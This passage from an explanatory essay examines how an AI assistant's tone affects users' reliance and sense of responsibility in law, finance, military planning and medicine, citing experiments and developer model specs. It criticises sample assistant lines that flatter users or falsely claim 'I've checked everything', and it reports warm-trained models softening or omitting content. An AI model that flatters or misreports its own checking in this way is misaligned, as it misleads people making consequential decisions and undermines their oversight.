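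A lawyer in Delaware did better by accepting responsibility. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An assistant that told a lawyer in this position "anyone would have missed it" could do a lot of damage by discouraging them from accepting responsibility.

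Legal rules and guidance differ on how much lawyers must check an AI tool's work. One US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking when a lawyer's experience with a tool gives reason to rely on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because developers update models constantly and last week's experience may not apply today.

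That criticism also applies to tone. If a familiar persona does make a lawyer less careful, it will do so after months of good experiences, which is when the opinion permits her to check less. A rule requiring her to open every case she cites would protect her client even if she felt no responsibility.

### A customer with linked accounts

In finance, the person who consults the assistant often has no professional duty. A registered investment adviser in the United States has a fiduciary duty to act in clients' best interest, even when using an AI assistant, and regulators can penalize an adviser who breaches it. A customer who asks the same assistant about her own savings is accountable to no one, except perhaps her family, and bears any loss herself.

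Someone deciding alone what to do with her own money has nobody to question her reasoning, so she depends more on her own sense of responsibility. If an AI assistant's friendly tone weakens it, the harm could be greater for her than for an adviser whose firm will review the recommendation anyway. But having her own money at stake may also make her rely less on the assistant. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, even small stakes made people consult a misleading AI less often.

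In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories", which the assistant uses to personalise its replies. According to Rahman and colleagues, OpenAI illustrated the feature at its launch with two replies to the same request about saving money. Both recommend spending less and automating savings, but one uses the user's location and salary. ChatGPT also adapts its manner by asking users questions such as "Do you like this personality?"

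The feature can therefore tailor both the style of the advice and the arguments for it. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with stock rankings suggests that tailoring the arguments matters much more than tailoring the style, although its participants had no money at risk.

Suppose a customer connects her bank and pension accounts to an AI assistant and asks whether she can afford to put £20,000 into shares. The assistant has her balances and salary, but no record of the £15,000 she borrowed from her brother and has to repay in the spring. Whether it replies "Great news, you can afford this!" or "This investment is affordable", it leaves out the debt. The connected accounts may make either reply seem better informed than it is. A licensed adviser would normally ask about debts before recommending an investment, regardless of how responsible the adviser felt.

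More than 200 million people ask generative AI for financial advice every month, according to Rahman and colleagues, who cite the personal finance company NerdWallet. Among surveyed Americans who had followed such advice, one in five acted immediately without asking a follow-up question, and nearly a third said following it had hurt their finances.

The second figure is worrying but hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say the same about a human adviser or their own ideas. Whether an investment makes or loses money is also an unreliable guide to whether it was sound. Acting at once may be sensible too, when the advice is to cancel an unused subscription. These figures cover reliance and its reported results, so they don't show whether the assistant's tone had any influence, or whether the people who lost money felt the decision was their own.

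### Commanders and confidence scores

Armed forces assign responsibility more strictly than banks do. US Navy Regulations hold a captain responsible for her ship even while she sleeps, and she may lose her command if a negligent collision happens then. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the same principle applies to AI, and that a commander may delegate a task to a machine, as to a subordinate, but remains responsible for the result.

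The systems Filler has in mind include some that predict an adversary's intentions or recommend striking first, and autonomous weapons that attack certain kinds of target within limits set by a commander. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A program that only drafts a plan or ranks targets for an officer to consider is not a weapon, so the directive does less to govern how it presents its advice.

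Filler thinks such advice can dilute responsibility in two ways. A forecast that gives a high probability of attack may make a commander feel that the technology required a strike, rather than that she chose it. Leaders can also use AI as a "moral car wash", claiming that they knew and controlled too little to be accountable. Responsibility then falls on subordinates who had no practical way to intervene and who are in Elish's moral crumple zone.

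Cummings worried about easy, cheerful interfaces, while Filler worries about dry layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks. A planning assistant that reported "probability of hostile intent: 94%" in a grave tone would be a good example of the problem Filler describes.

Filler also casts doubt on Cummings's argument about distance, citing research suggesting that long hours of high-definition surveillance often make drone crews feel close to the people they kill and expose crews to moral injury, which is lasting distress over acts that violate one's own conscience. Critics have often assumed that crews feel detached. Physical distance therefore need not reduce felt responsibility if the screen shows the consequences clearly. An assistant that summarises a strike in two pleasant sentences might make crews feel more detached than the video does.

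Filler argues that AI systems can make it easier to hold a commander to account by recording what information she had and which options she rejected. If she knows that someone will read the log, she also has an audience for her reasoning before she decides. Detailed logs don't solve the problem by themselves, because somebody still has to answer for what they show.

Filler points out that a commander who refuses a system that could spare civilians, just so that she can feel innocent, accepts avoidable deaths. Her mistake is similar to that of the doctor who keeps every patient in hospital. The aim is therefore not to have commanders reject AI advice.

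Filler did not test these arguments on commanders or measure how responsible they felt. The experiments on tone described so far did not test military planners either. Their participants were people such as quiz players, small investors and charity donors, and the results may apply poorly to officers who have very little time. A doctor who feels responsible can order a kidney test, but a commander with two minutes to respond to an apparent missile launch may have nothing further to check. Filler argues that commanders have to take responsibility earlier, when they set the rules of engagement and the limits within which a system may act. If that is right, how responsible officers feel during planning matters more than how they feel at the moment of the strike.

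### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override a system's output and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much. The Article does not regulate tone or require anyone to feel responsible.

It does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems embedded in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

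Even then, Article 14 will cover only part of these four fields. It would apply to an assistant built into a high-risk medical device and to software that decides whether a customer is creditworthy. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to draft a brief or a customer's request for investment advice. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

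How much Article 14 helps the doctor depends on whether being aware of automation bias reduces it. In Skitka's experiment, training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A doctor with similar training could still miss the kidney test if nothing on her screen mentioned it. Being able to override the assistant would not help her, because she would see no reason to do it.

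## Experiments on matching tone to the stakes

Premise 4 of the argument about tone is that changing an assistant's tone would restore users' sense of responsibility without unacceptable drawbacks. A doctor who sees no reason to question a cheerful recommendation might look again at a grave one. Some experiments have made the comparison needed to test this premise by varying both a machine's manner and the seriousness of the task. But they measured compliance, accuracy or intentions, not how responsible people felt, and some results suggest that a sterner manner makes people defer to the machine more.

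### A serious robot and a playful one

Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003) tested two competing predictions in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*. The *positivity hypothesis* is that people comply more with a cheerful, extraverted robot whatever the task. The *matching hypothesis* is that they comply more with a robot whose appearance and manner suit the seriousness of the task.

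In one experiment, a robot asked people to do some physical exercises and spoke either playfully or seriously. People exercised for 53 seconds with the serious robot and 25 seconds with the playful one. They also rated the serious robot as smarter and the playful one as slightly more obnoxious. In the next experiment, people who were asked to exercise complied more with the serious robot, as before. Others got a more entertaining task, guessing the flavours of jellybeans and inventing combinations of them, and they complied more with the playful robot, so people weren't simply put off by its joking.

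The worry about tone assumes something like the positivity hypothesis, in which friendliness makes people more likely to comply with a machine. If the matching hypothesis is right, a doctor on a hospital ward is less inclined to follow a breezy assistant than a serious one, because a breezy manner doesn't suit the job. Making the assistant more serious might then make her more likely to follow whatever it recommended, including a discharge without a kidney test.

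Extra compliance would be useful if the assistant told a doctor to order a test before the patient leaves. The robot experiments can't show whether a serious manner would also make her accept bad advice, because the robot's requests were harmless and nobody had to judge whether it was right. Exercise is also "serious" only in that it is tedious and good for you. Stretching for another 28 seconds takes effort, but it doesn't require believing a doubtful claim. The ratings of the robot's intelligence are more worrying, because a doctor who thinks an assistant is smart has a reason to believe it.

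### Interrupting, pressing and waiting

Engineers use the term *automation etiquette* for conventions that cover a machine's wording and also its other behavior, such as whether it interrupts, waits or presses the user to move on. Miller, an early writer on the subject, complained in 2000 that clever interfaces too often behaved like small children, interrupting people to show off and carrying on long after anyone was interested.

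Good etiquette in this sense means behaving appropriately, which sometimes requires interrupting someone. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, give the example of an airline pilot who is landing. Interrupting her with a baseball score would be inappropriate, but interrupting to tell her that the landing gear has malfunctioned would be appropriate.

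The best-known experiment is reported in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004). Sixteen people, some of them pilots, diagnosed engine faults in a flight simulator with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and it either behaved considerately or broke the rules of etiquette, for instance by interrupting repeatedly. Guyton (2021) reports in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust in Non-Personified Technology* that people did nearly as well with the considerate aid at 60% reliability as with the inconsiderate one at 80%. Good etiquette therefore made up for almost 20 percentage points of reliability, though an estimate from 16 people is very rough.

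Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that trust followed the same pattern. This is less welcome than the gain in performance, because people who trust an aid that is wrong 40% of the time about as much as one that is wrong 20% of the time are judging it partly by how polite it is. The experiment had no low-stakes task, so it can't show whether etiquette matters more or less when a mistake could be fatal.

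Delaying messages until the user is less busy also has drawbacks. Dorneich and colleagues built a wearable system for soldiers that used brain and heart signals to estimate how busy they were. When a soldier was overloaded, the system sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld device as text and announced important ones with a louder tone. With this help, overloaded soldiers did better on their main task but were less aware of what was happening in their other tasks. Similarly, if an assistant held back its note about the kidney test because the doctor was busy with another patient, the pneumonia patient might go home before the doctor read it.

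In *Could you be a little nicer?* (2009), de Visser, Shaw and colleagues had 14 people send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation, with recommendations from an aid whose tone of voice was friendly or rude. People were more accurate when the aid sounded rude. They were less aware of the situation when the aid was friendly and only 60% reliable than under any other combination of tone and reliability. This fits the worry that a friendly manner makes people less alert just when they need to be. But the researchers called their results preliminary, and they measured awareness rather than how responsible people felt.

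### Taxis and battlefields

Guyton's experiment at Clemson University separated the stakes from the task unusually well. The analysis covered 204 students, who had ten seconds at a time to find the closest pair of markers on a map. Half dispatched taxis to customers, and the other half matched friendly military units with enemy ones. The task was otherwise the same, and the students regarded the battlefield version as more critical. An automated aid listed possible pairs, either in no particular order or with the best at the top, and was right 80% or 60% of the time.

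After each attempt, students saw polite or rude feedback. The polite version praised correct answers and softened mistakes with messages such as "I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one". The rude version confirmed correct answers without praise and blamed students for mistakes, as in "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare". Its criticism appeared in red with exclamation marks.

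| Task | Correct with polite feedback | Correct with rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatching taxis | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Battlefield | 65.6% | 65.3% |

Rude feedback improved accuracy by 4.6 points in the taxi task, or a little under 0.3 standard deviations, and made no difference in the battlefield task. The thesis's analysis exaggerates how certain the differences between groups are, because it treats each student's four blocks of 50 trials as if they came from four different people.

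The published paper, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality*, by Guyton, Pak and Rovira, helps explain the gain. Rude feedback increased automation bias and reliance on the aid. This improved results when the aid put the best pair first and was right 80% of the time, because following it was then a good strategy. But rude feedback also made the work feel harder and left students less confident in themselves.

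An assistant can be grave without being rude, but a warning such as "an error here could kill him" resembles the rude feedback in drawing attention to the consequences of failure. If it shook the doctor's confidence in her own judgement, she might rely on the assistant more. The students who received praise and encouragement were more confident of managing without the aid. Similarly, "You've looked after him so well" could make the doctor more willing to trust her own judgement over the assistant's, though that would not help if she already wanted to discharge him.

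It isn't clear why rudeness mattered less in the battlefield task. One suggestion, according to Pak and colleagues, is that rude feedback made students more alert. The battlefield task might have done that already, so rudeness had no further effect. But then students with polite feedback should have done better on the battlefield task than on the taxi task, and they scored only about one point higher. Perhaps people pay less attention to a machine's manner when the task seems serious. If so, the doctor would be harder to influence through tone, which would be good for her. It is also possible that the students didn't feel much was at stake in either task, since no real soldiers or customers depended on them.

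### Polite answers that were false

Pak and colleagues followed the Clemson study with a chatbot experiment in which the stakes were fixed and low. Students answered 30 difficult quiz questions, and 120 of the students used a simulated chatbot that gave false answers to nine of the questions. Some saw its answers in a neutral tone, and others saw versions with politeness markers such as "with respect". The two groups trusted the chatbot about equally.

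Students chose the chatbot's false answer on 25% of questions when it was neutral and 20% when it was polite (p < 0.001). These seem to be percentages of all 30 questions, because otherwise overall scores could not have been so high. If so, students accepted about seven and a half of the nine false answers from the neutral chatbot and six from the polite one. They also accepted slightly fewer true answers from the polite chatbot, about 18.6 out of 21 compared with 19.2 from the neutral one. Overall scores were 69% with the polite chatbot, 68% with the neutral one and 39% without a chatbot.

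The polite group also found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues think politeness made them pay more attention to the answers. Another possible explanation is that the rewriting changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. One false answer credited Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian architect, and its polite version ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". An attentive student might well have taken that as a hint of doubt. If other false answers contained similar phrases, the students were partly responding to those hints.

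This result seems to contradict the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, in which people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers. But that chatbot exclaimed "Amazing question!" and used emojis, whereas a polite phrase like "with respect" can make an assistant sound more formal and distant. Courtesy and warmth may therefore have opposite effects on reliance, even though people might describe both as making an assistant nicer.

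### Supportive and precise advice

In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) varied both an assistant's style and how risky the situation was in one experiment. The 227 participants read about Anna, who asked a chatbot either about a security alert on her account or about wearing a mask on the bus. In the high-risk versions, Anna was older and the danger was closer. For example, her password had already leaked, or another outbreak was said to be coming.

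The chatbot gave Anna much the same steps in two styles. The precise reply was a short numbered list of instructions. The supportive one acknowledged her unease, asked what worried her and offered further help. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and how likely they would be to follow its advice in her place. Su distinguished *cognitive trust*, confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, from *affective trust*, a sense that the adviser cares and is safe to confide in.

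The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044) and lowered cognitive trust by 0.26, though the second effect was not quite significant (p = 0.079). Neither effect differed significantly between the high-risk and low-risk situations, but the level of risk did change how closely affective trust was linked to following the advice.

| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
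|---|---|---|
| Affective | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Cognitive | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The figures show how much each extra point of trust raised people's stated likelihood of following the advice, on a seven-point scale. Affective trust mattered only when the risk was low, and the difference between the two situations was significant (p = 0.011). Cognitive trust mattered in both situations and seemed to matter more when the risk was high, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.092). If a doctor resembles these participants, an air of competence would make her considerably more likely to follow advice about a dangerous discharge, but a caring manner would have little effect.

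That makes the fourth premise look less promising, because a more professional tone when the stakes are high would probably build the kind of trust that leads people to follow advice in those situations. Su did not assign trust at random, though, so this inference may be wrong. People may have thought the chatbot competent because they already agreed with what it told Anna.

The estimated effects of style on intentions were also small. Through affective trust, the supportive style changed people's stated likelihood of following the advice by less than 0.04 points in either direction. Through cognitive trust, it lowered that likelihood by 0.22 points at low risk and 0.04 at high risk. Only the 0.22-point effect was statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly from the effect at high risk.

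Su's two styles also differed in more than tone. In the security scenario, the supportive reply was more than four times as long as the precise one and included several questions before the advice. Yet participants found it only slightly more supportive, 5.69 compared with 5.36 out of seven (p = 0.054). They rated the risk in the high-risk situations at an average of only 6.4 out of ten, compared with 5.2 for the low-risk ones. Their own accounts and health were not in danger, and they reported what they would do rather than doing it.

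### Seriousness, politeness, pressure and precision

Changing an assistant's tone can alter several things at once, and these experiments suggest that they don't all affect people in the same direction. An instruction to "be serious" might make an assistant more formal, insistent and concise, and less encouraging. If the doctor then relied on the assistant more, it would be hard to know which change was responsible.

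Pressure seems the riskiest tone. Parasuraman and Miller's interruptions distracted people from the fault they were diagnosing, and the rude feedback at Clemson lowered students' confidence in their own ability. An assistant that kept demanding a decision about the discharge could have both effects on a doctor. Courteous phrases have a better record, since they went with less acceptance of false answers in Pak's quiz. A grave reply can still include them, as in "With respect, his kidneys have not been tested since Monday."

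A serious but polite tone has the least evidence on the question that matters most here. Goetz and colleagues isolated this tone fairly well, but their robot gave no advice that could be wrong. An experiment would need to compare a serious assistant with a cheerful one that makes the same occasional mistakes, in both high-stakes and low-stakes tasks. *Mind the Style* (2026) treats the effects of style as dependent on the task and on what users expect, so results from tasks about jellybeans or taxis may not transfer to a hospital.

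Precision is the hardest to separate from content. If a precise reply gave the doctor the date of the last kidney test, she might order another because of the date rather than the tone. Su's precise chatbot was brief and orderly but gave no extra evidence, and it raised confidence in its competence only slightly, if at all. Expertise may be easier to convey through an assistant's apparent knowledge than through its tone. In a low-stakes negotiation in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), making an AI more expert improved most measures, including how well users thought they had achieved their goals. Making it warmer also improved users' evaluations, but they used less empathic language with it.

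Higher compliance does not measure how responsible someone feels. A person who exercises for longer at a serious robot's request may see the effort as entirely her own. A doctor who orders the test after a grave warning may feel that she took charge of the decision, or that she did as she was told.

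## Whether models should change register when stakes are high

Nobody has shown that a more serious tone from the assistant would make the doctor feel more responsible, but its developers still have to choose its tone. Some arguments for a more serious tone don't depend on how responsible she feels. Developers could also leave the tone unchanged and use other methods, some of them better tested, to make sure she makes the decision herself.

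### The case for a graver tone

People use tone to tell each other how much something matters. A consultant who stops joking halfway through a handover has warned her junior about the next patient before giving any details. An assistant that discusses a risky discharge cheerfully gives no such warning, and may even suggest that the discharge is routine. On this view, a cheerful tone in a dangerous case is misleading, whether or not it changes how responsible the doctor feels.

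Another argument for changing register is respect for the patient. If the discharge damaged his kidneys, his family would probably be upset to learn that his doctor had approved it after reading "Good news, he can go home today!" Cummings objected to the cartoon dog in the military planning program for a similar reason. Changing the wording also takes the doctor almost no time, whereas a compulsory form or a second signature slows every discharge.

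A graver tone could, however, make bad advice more convincing. People complied more with a serious robot than a playful one when asked to exercise, and thought the serious robot smarter. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, cite research that may explain why advice could work the same way. People who can't judge the quality of advice have to go by surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. The doctor can judge some of what the assistant tells her, but she may know little about how a new antibiotic affects the kidneys, and would rely on those cues most for advice about that.

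Developers could reduce this risk by having models convey how serious the consequences are without sounding more confident in their advice. A model that says "This drug could injure his kidneys, and nothing in the chart rules that out" sounds serious while making its uncertainty clear. "After careful review, discharge is appropriate" also sounds serious, but it could encourage her to defer to the model.

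Users may also mistake seriousness for coldness. Bertina and Shakeri cite research suggesting that people tell chatbots private things partly because they fear embarrassment and judgement less than they would with a person. If a solemn assistant brings back that fear, a junior doctor may not admit that she forgot to order a kidney test, and a patient may understate how much he drinks. Missing or inaccurate information would do the most harm in dangerous cases. But good surgeons are both serious and kind, so the objection applies only to a serious register that is also cold.

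The assistant also has to recognise when the stakes are high, and it often can't tell from the request. "Is 400 mg too much?" might come from a nurse, a novelist or a frightened parent. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 100 involve a consequential decision. A model that recognises 90 of them but also treats 5% of the other 9,900 as consequential would give 585 solemn replies, 495 of them about ordinary matters. The ten requests it missed would also become more dangerous, because users who had learned that the assistant turns grave when something is wrong would take its cheerfulness as a sign of safety.

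If a hospital made its assistant solemn all the time to avoid such mistakes, the staff would probably stop noticing the tone, even though most questions on a ward are serious. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern with reminders in electronic health records. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, they report that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. Staff would have even less reason to keep paying attention to a solemn tone, because the tone alone, unlike those reminders, doesn't name anything to do.

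An experienced doctor may find a solemn tone patronising because she already knows the stakes. OpenAI (2025) raised a similar concern in an earlier version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. It told them to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, partly because users "may find them condescending". A first-time investor might welcome a warning that would irritate a fund manager. Letting people switch warnings off would respect that difference, but some people who need the warnings would switch them off too.

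A persona that has joked with the doctor for months and suddenly turns solemn might also seem insincere. For spoken conversations, OpenAI's 2025 guidance ruled out changes in how the assistant speaks unless the user asked for them. But people accept such changes from each other, as when a joking surgeon turns serious to explain the risks of an operation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its model to have, lets Claude adapt its tone to the setting as a good actor would, while its underlying values and personality stay the same. The assistant might help by giving a reason for the change. "I'm less relaxed about this one, because there's no recent kidney test" explains the new tone and draws attention to the missing test.

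### Keeping the warmth and changing the content

Most of these problems shrink if the assistant keeps its usual tone when stakes are high and changes only what it tells the doctor. A friendly assistant can mention the missing test in its first sentence, list what it couldn't check, and say that discharge should depend on the test result. If it overestimates the stakes of a trivial request, the user gets an unnecessary fact rather than a lecture. A doctor who uses it every day also has a reason to keep reading its messages, because it points out a different gap each time.

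The experiments on greetings, praise and emojis also give little reason to remove warmth for its own sake, since only the quiz linked warmth to more agreement with wrong answers. Warmth may even prevent some mistakes, for example by making it easier for a nervous junior doctor to ask a question.

The main difficulty is that a model's tone may affect its content. Training models to be warm made them less accurate in the Oxford experiments, so a developer who asks for friendly wording and frank content may get softened content as well. Developers could check for this by comparing what a model includes and omits in its warm and neutral replies, especially when the user clearly wants a particular answer. If the warm replies mention missing tests less often, the developer has to change the tone after all.

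In a high-stakes reply, an assistant should not say "I've checked everything" or "anyone would have missed it" unless it has evidence for the claim, whatever tone the user prefers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI has moved towards letting users decide the tone. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer.

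Some defaults are harder to change. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one merely because they seem to hope for a certain answer. A doctor who likes a cheerful assistant can have one, but her obvious wish to send a patient home should not affect the assistant's assessment of him.

The new guidance on agency is the part of OpenAI's Model Spec update most relevant to users' sense of responsibility. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model substituting its own judgement for the user's, "risking paternalism or worse". The model can instead raise consequences the user has overlooked and "help the user reflect", without treating its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

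Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The discharge is a difficult case, because respecting the doctor's decision means letting her take a risk with her patient's kidneys.

The 2025 version was more specific: in high-stakes situations, OpenAI wanted "heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty", which changes the content of a reply more than its tone. The default tone was a colleague's rather than a close friend's, though the subject or the user's style could shift it. The model was supposed to be warm and hopeful without putting a "cheerful spin" on things, and it was not allowed to tell even white lies to make someone feel better. OpenAI also considered it a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. That would rule out a summary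 that deliberately hid the missing kidney test behind "no concerns identified".

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published seven months before the rewrite, explains that context alone can shift defaults such as tone, while only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. This is a practical reason not to rely on tone for safety. A doctor who writes "yay, can he go home??" might unintentionally make a grave assistant cheerful, but the assistant should mention the missing test in either tone.

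Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on general aims, such as being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic applies this to flattery. She says that telling someone something "that's hard to hear" can be a way of caring for them if it isn't harsh, and that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". Her view is close to the case for saying frank things warmly.

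Users can also choose how an assistant talks to them. In late 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT preset personalities, including Professional, Friendly, Candid and Quirky, and then added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. The choice carries over from one conversation to the next. Someone who picks Quirky while planning a party may still get that personality when asking about chest pain, unless the model adjusts by itself.

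Little is known about how reliably models make that adjustment. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's guidance, which at the time still included detailed advice on style. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible. To learn whether stakes change a model's register, researchers would need to compare its responses to pairs of requests that differ only in what is at risk, and score tone separately from content.

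The available evidence on older models is not encouraging. In the Oxford experiments, the warm models made no fewer extra errors, on average, when users mentioned high stakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1% in 2025. This may be no great loss, since stock disclaimers are easy to ignore, but they were a visible sign of caution in a high-stakes field.

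### Other ways to keep the decision with the user

An assistant can express uncertainty in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The researchers measured reliance, accuracy and confidence in the system, but not how responsible people felt. An assistant that hedged everything could also lead people to ignore good advice, so these phrases are useful only when the assistant is actually unsure.

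This result complicates a proposal to stop AI systems from calling themselves "I", which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long supported. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke makes the more limited claim that developers' choices about first-person pronouns and similar features affect how human a model seems. Reinecke also doubts that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users.

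Removing "I" from an assistant's answers would not prevent the false claims that shift responsibility most. "Double-checking confirms that the case is real" misleads a lawyer as badly as "I double-checked". The cartoon guide Tom's first-person instructions also did not make people hold the card software more responsible. But removing "I" would rule out "I'm not sure", the wording that worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

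An assistant's use of "I" may matter more when it can act by itself. Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, predict that human-like cues will encourage trust in systems that assist people but may provoke suspicion of systems that make independent decisions. If so, a doctor might welcome "I" from an assistant that only gives advice but dislike it from one that can enter the discharge order. Curșeu and Radu did not test this prediction, which concerns acceptance rather than responsibility.

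Another method is to ask for the user's judgement before showing the advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first took no extra time overall, but it seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their first impressions. That would be a problem for the doctor, whose first impression is that her patient can go home.

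An interface can also force people to stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that adjusts its assistant to what users say they like could therefore remove the features that protect them from overreliance.

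The assistant can ask questions instead of giving explanations. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive issues were logically valid. People were better at spotting the flawed statements when the AI phrased its reasons as questions than when it explained them or gave no feedback. But the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions protect people from an AI that is wrong. The assistant also can't ask about something it has overlooked, such as the kidney test.

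In Liu and Wu's more recent trial, physicians who received cues during disagreements did best, which suggests that the timing of a prompt matters too. Diagnosing each case before seeing the AI's answer can't explain their advantage, because all the physicians did that. A cue for the discharge decision would have to respond to a missing test instead of a disagreement.

Hospitals can also name the person who must sign off. That tells a review panel whom to question, but it doesn't ensure that the person checks anything. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Peter LoDuca signed without checking. A signature might be more useful beside a specific statement, such as the date of the last kidney test, because the doctor would have to look that up. None of these experiments tested such a form.

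### The discharge answer in three versions

An upbeat assistant might tell the doctor:

"Great news, he can go home today! His temperature has been normal for 36 hours and his oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. There's been no kidney test since Monday's change of antibiotic. I've checked everything, and you've looked after him so well!"

A solemn one might keep the same recommendation and findings:

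"This decision could seriously harm your patient, and the responsibility for it is yours. Discharge today is reasonable. His temperature has been normal for 36 hours and his oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. He has not had a kidney test since his antibiotic was changed on Monday. Please consider this carefully before you proceed."

A plain version could change the advice:

"I would test his kidneys before he goes home. There's no result since Monday's change of antibiotic, and the new drug can injure them. If the result is normal, discharging him today is reasonable, because his temperature has been normal for 36 hours and his oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. I can't tell from the chart whether he is confused or drinking enough. What did you find when you examined him?"

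Each phrase has a different job, and researchers have tested only some of them, mostly in other settings.

| Phrase | What it might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Great news" | Make the discharge seem settled | Similar greetings did not raise trust in the flood experiment, but went with more agreement with wrong answers in the quiz |
| "I've checked everything" | Take over part of the doctor's job | No test of its effect on felt responsibility |
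| "You've looked after him so well" | Relieve her worry | No test of praise alone in a consequential decision |
| "The responsibility for it is yours" | Make her feel more responsible | A similar statement did not make Liu and Wu's physicians more accurate; they did not measure the feeling |
| "Please consider this carefully" | Make her check | Skitka's instruction to verify did not reduce errors |
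| "Test his kidneys before he goes home" | Give her a specific thing to do | No test of putting the gap first, though Liu and Wu's well-timed cues helped |
| "I can't tell from the chart" | Stop her relying on the assistant for what it doesn't know | First-person uncertainty reduced agreement and raised accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment |
| "What did you find when you examined him?" | Bring in evidence that only she has | Questions helped Danry and colleagues' participants, but not with medical decisions |

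To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to write the plain version's advice in all three tones.

The plain version also has drawbacks. The patient has to give blood and wait for the results, perhaps for most of the afternoon, and the doctor has to answer a question while other patients need her. She may also find the wording abrupt. Beginning with "I know you both want him home" would make it warmer without changing any facts.
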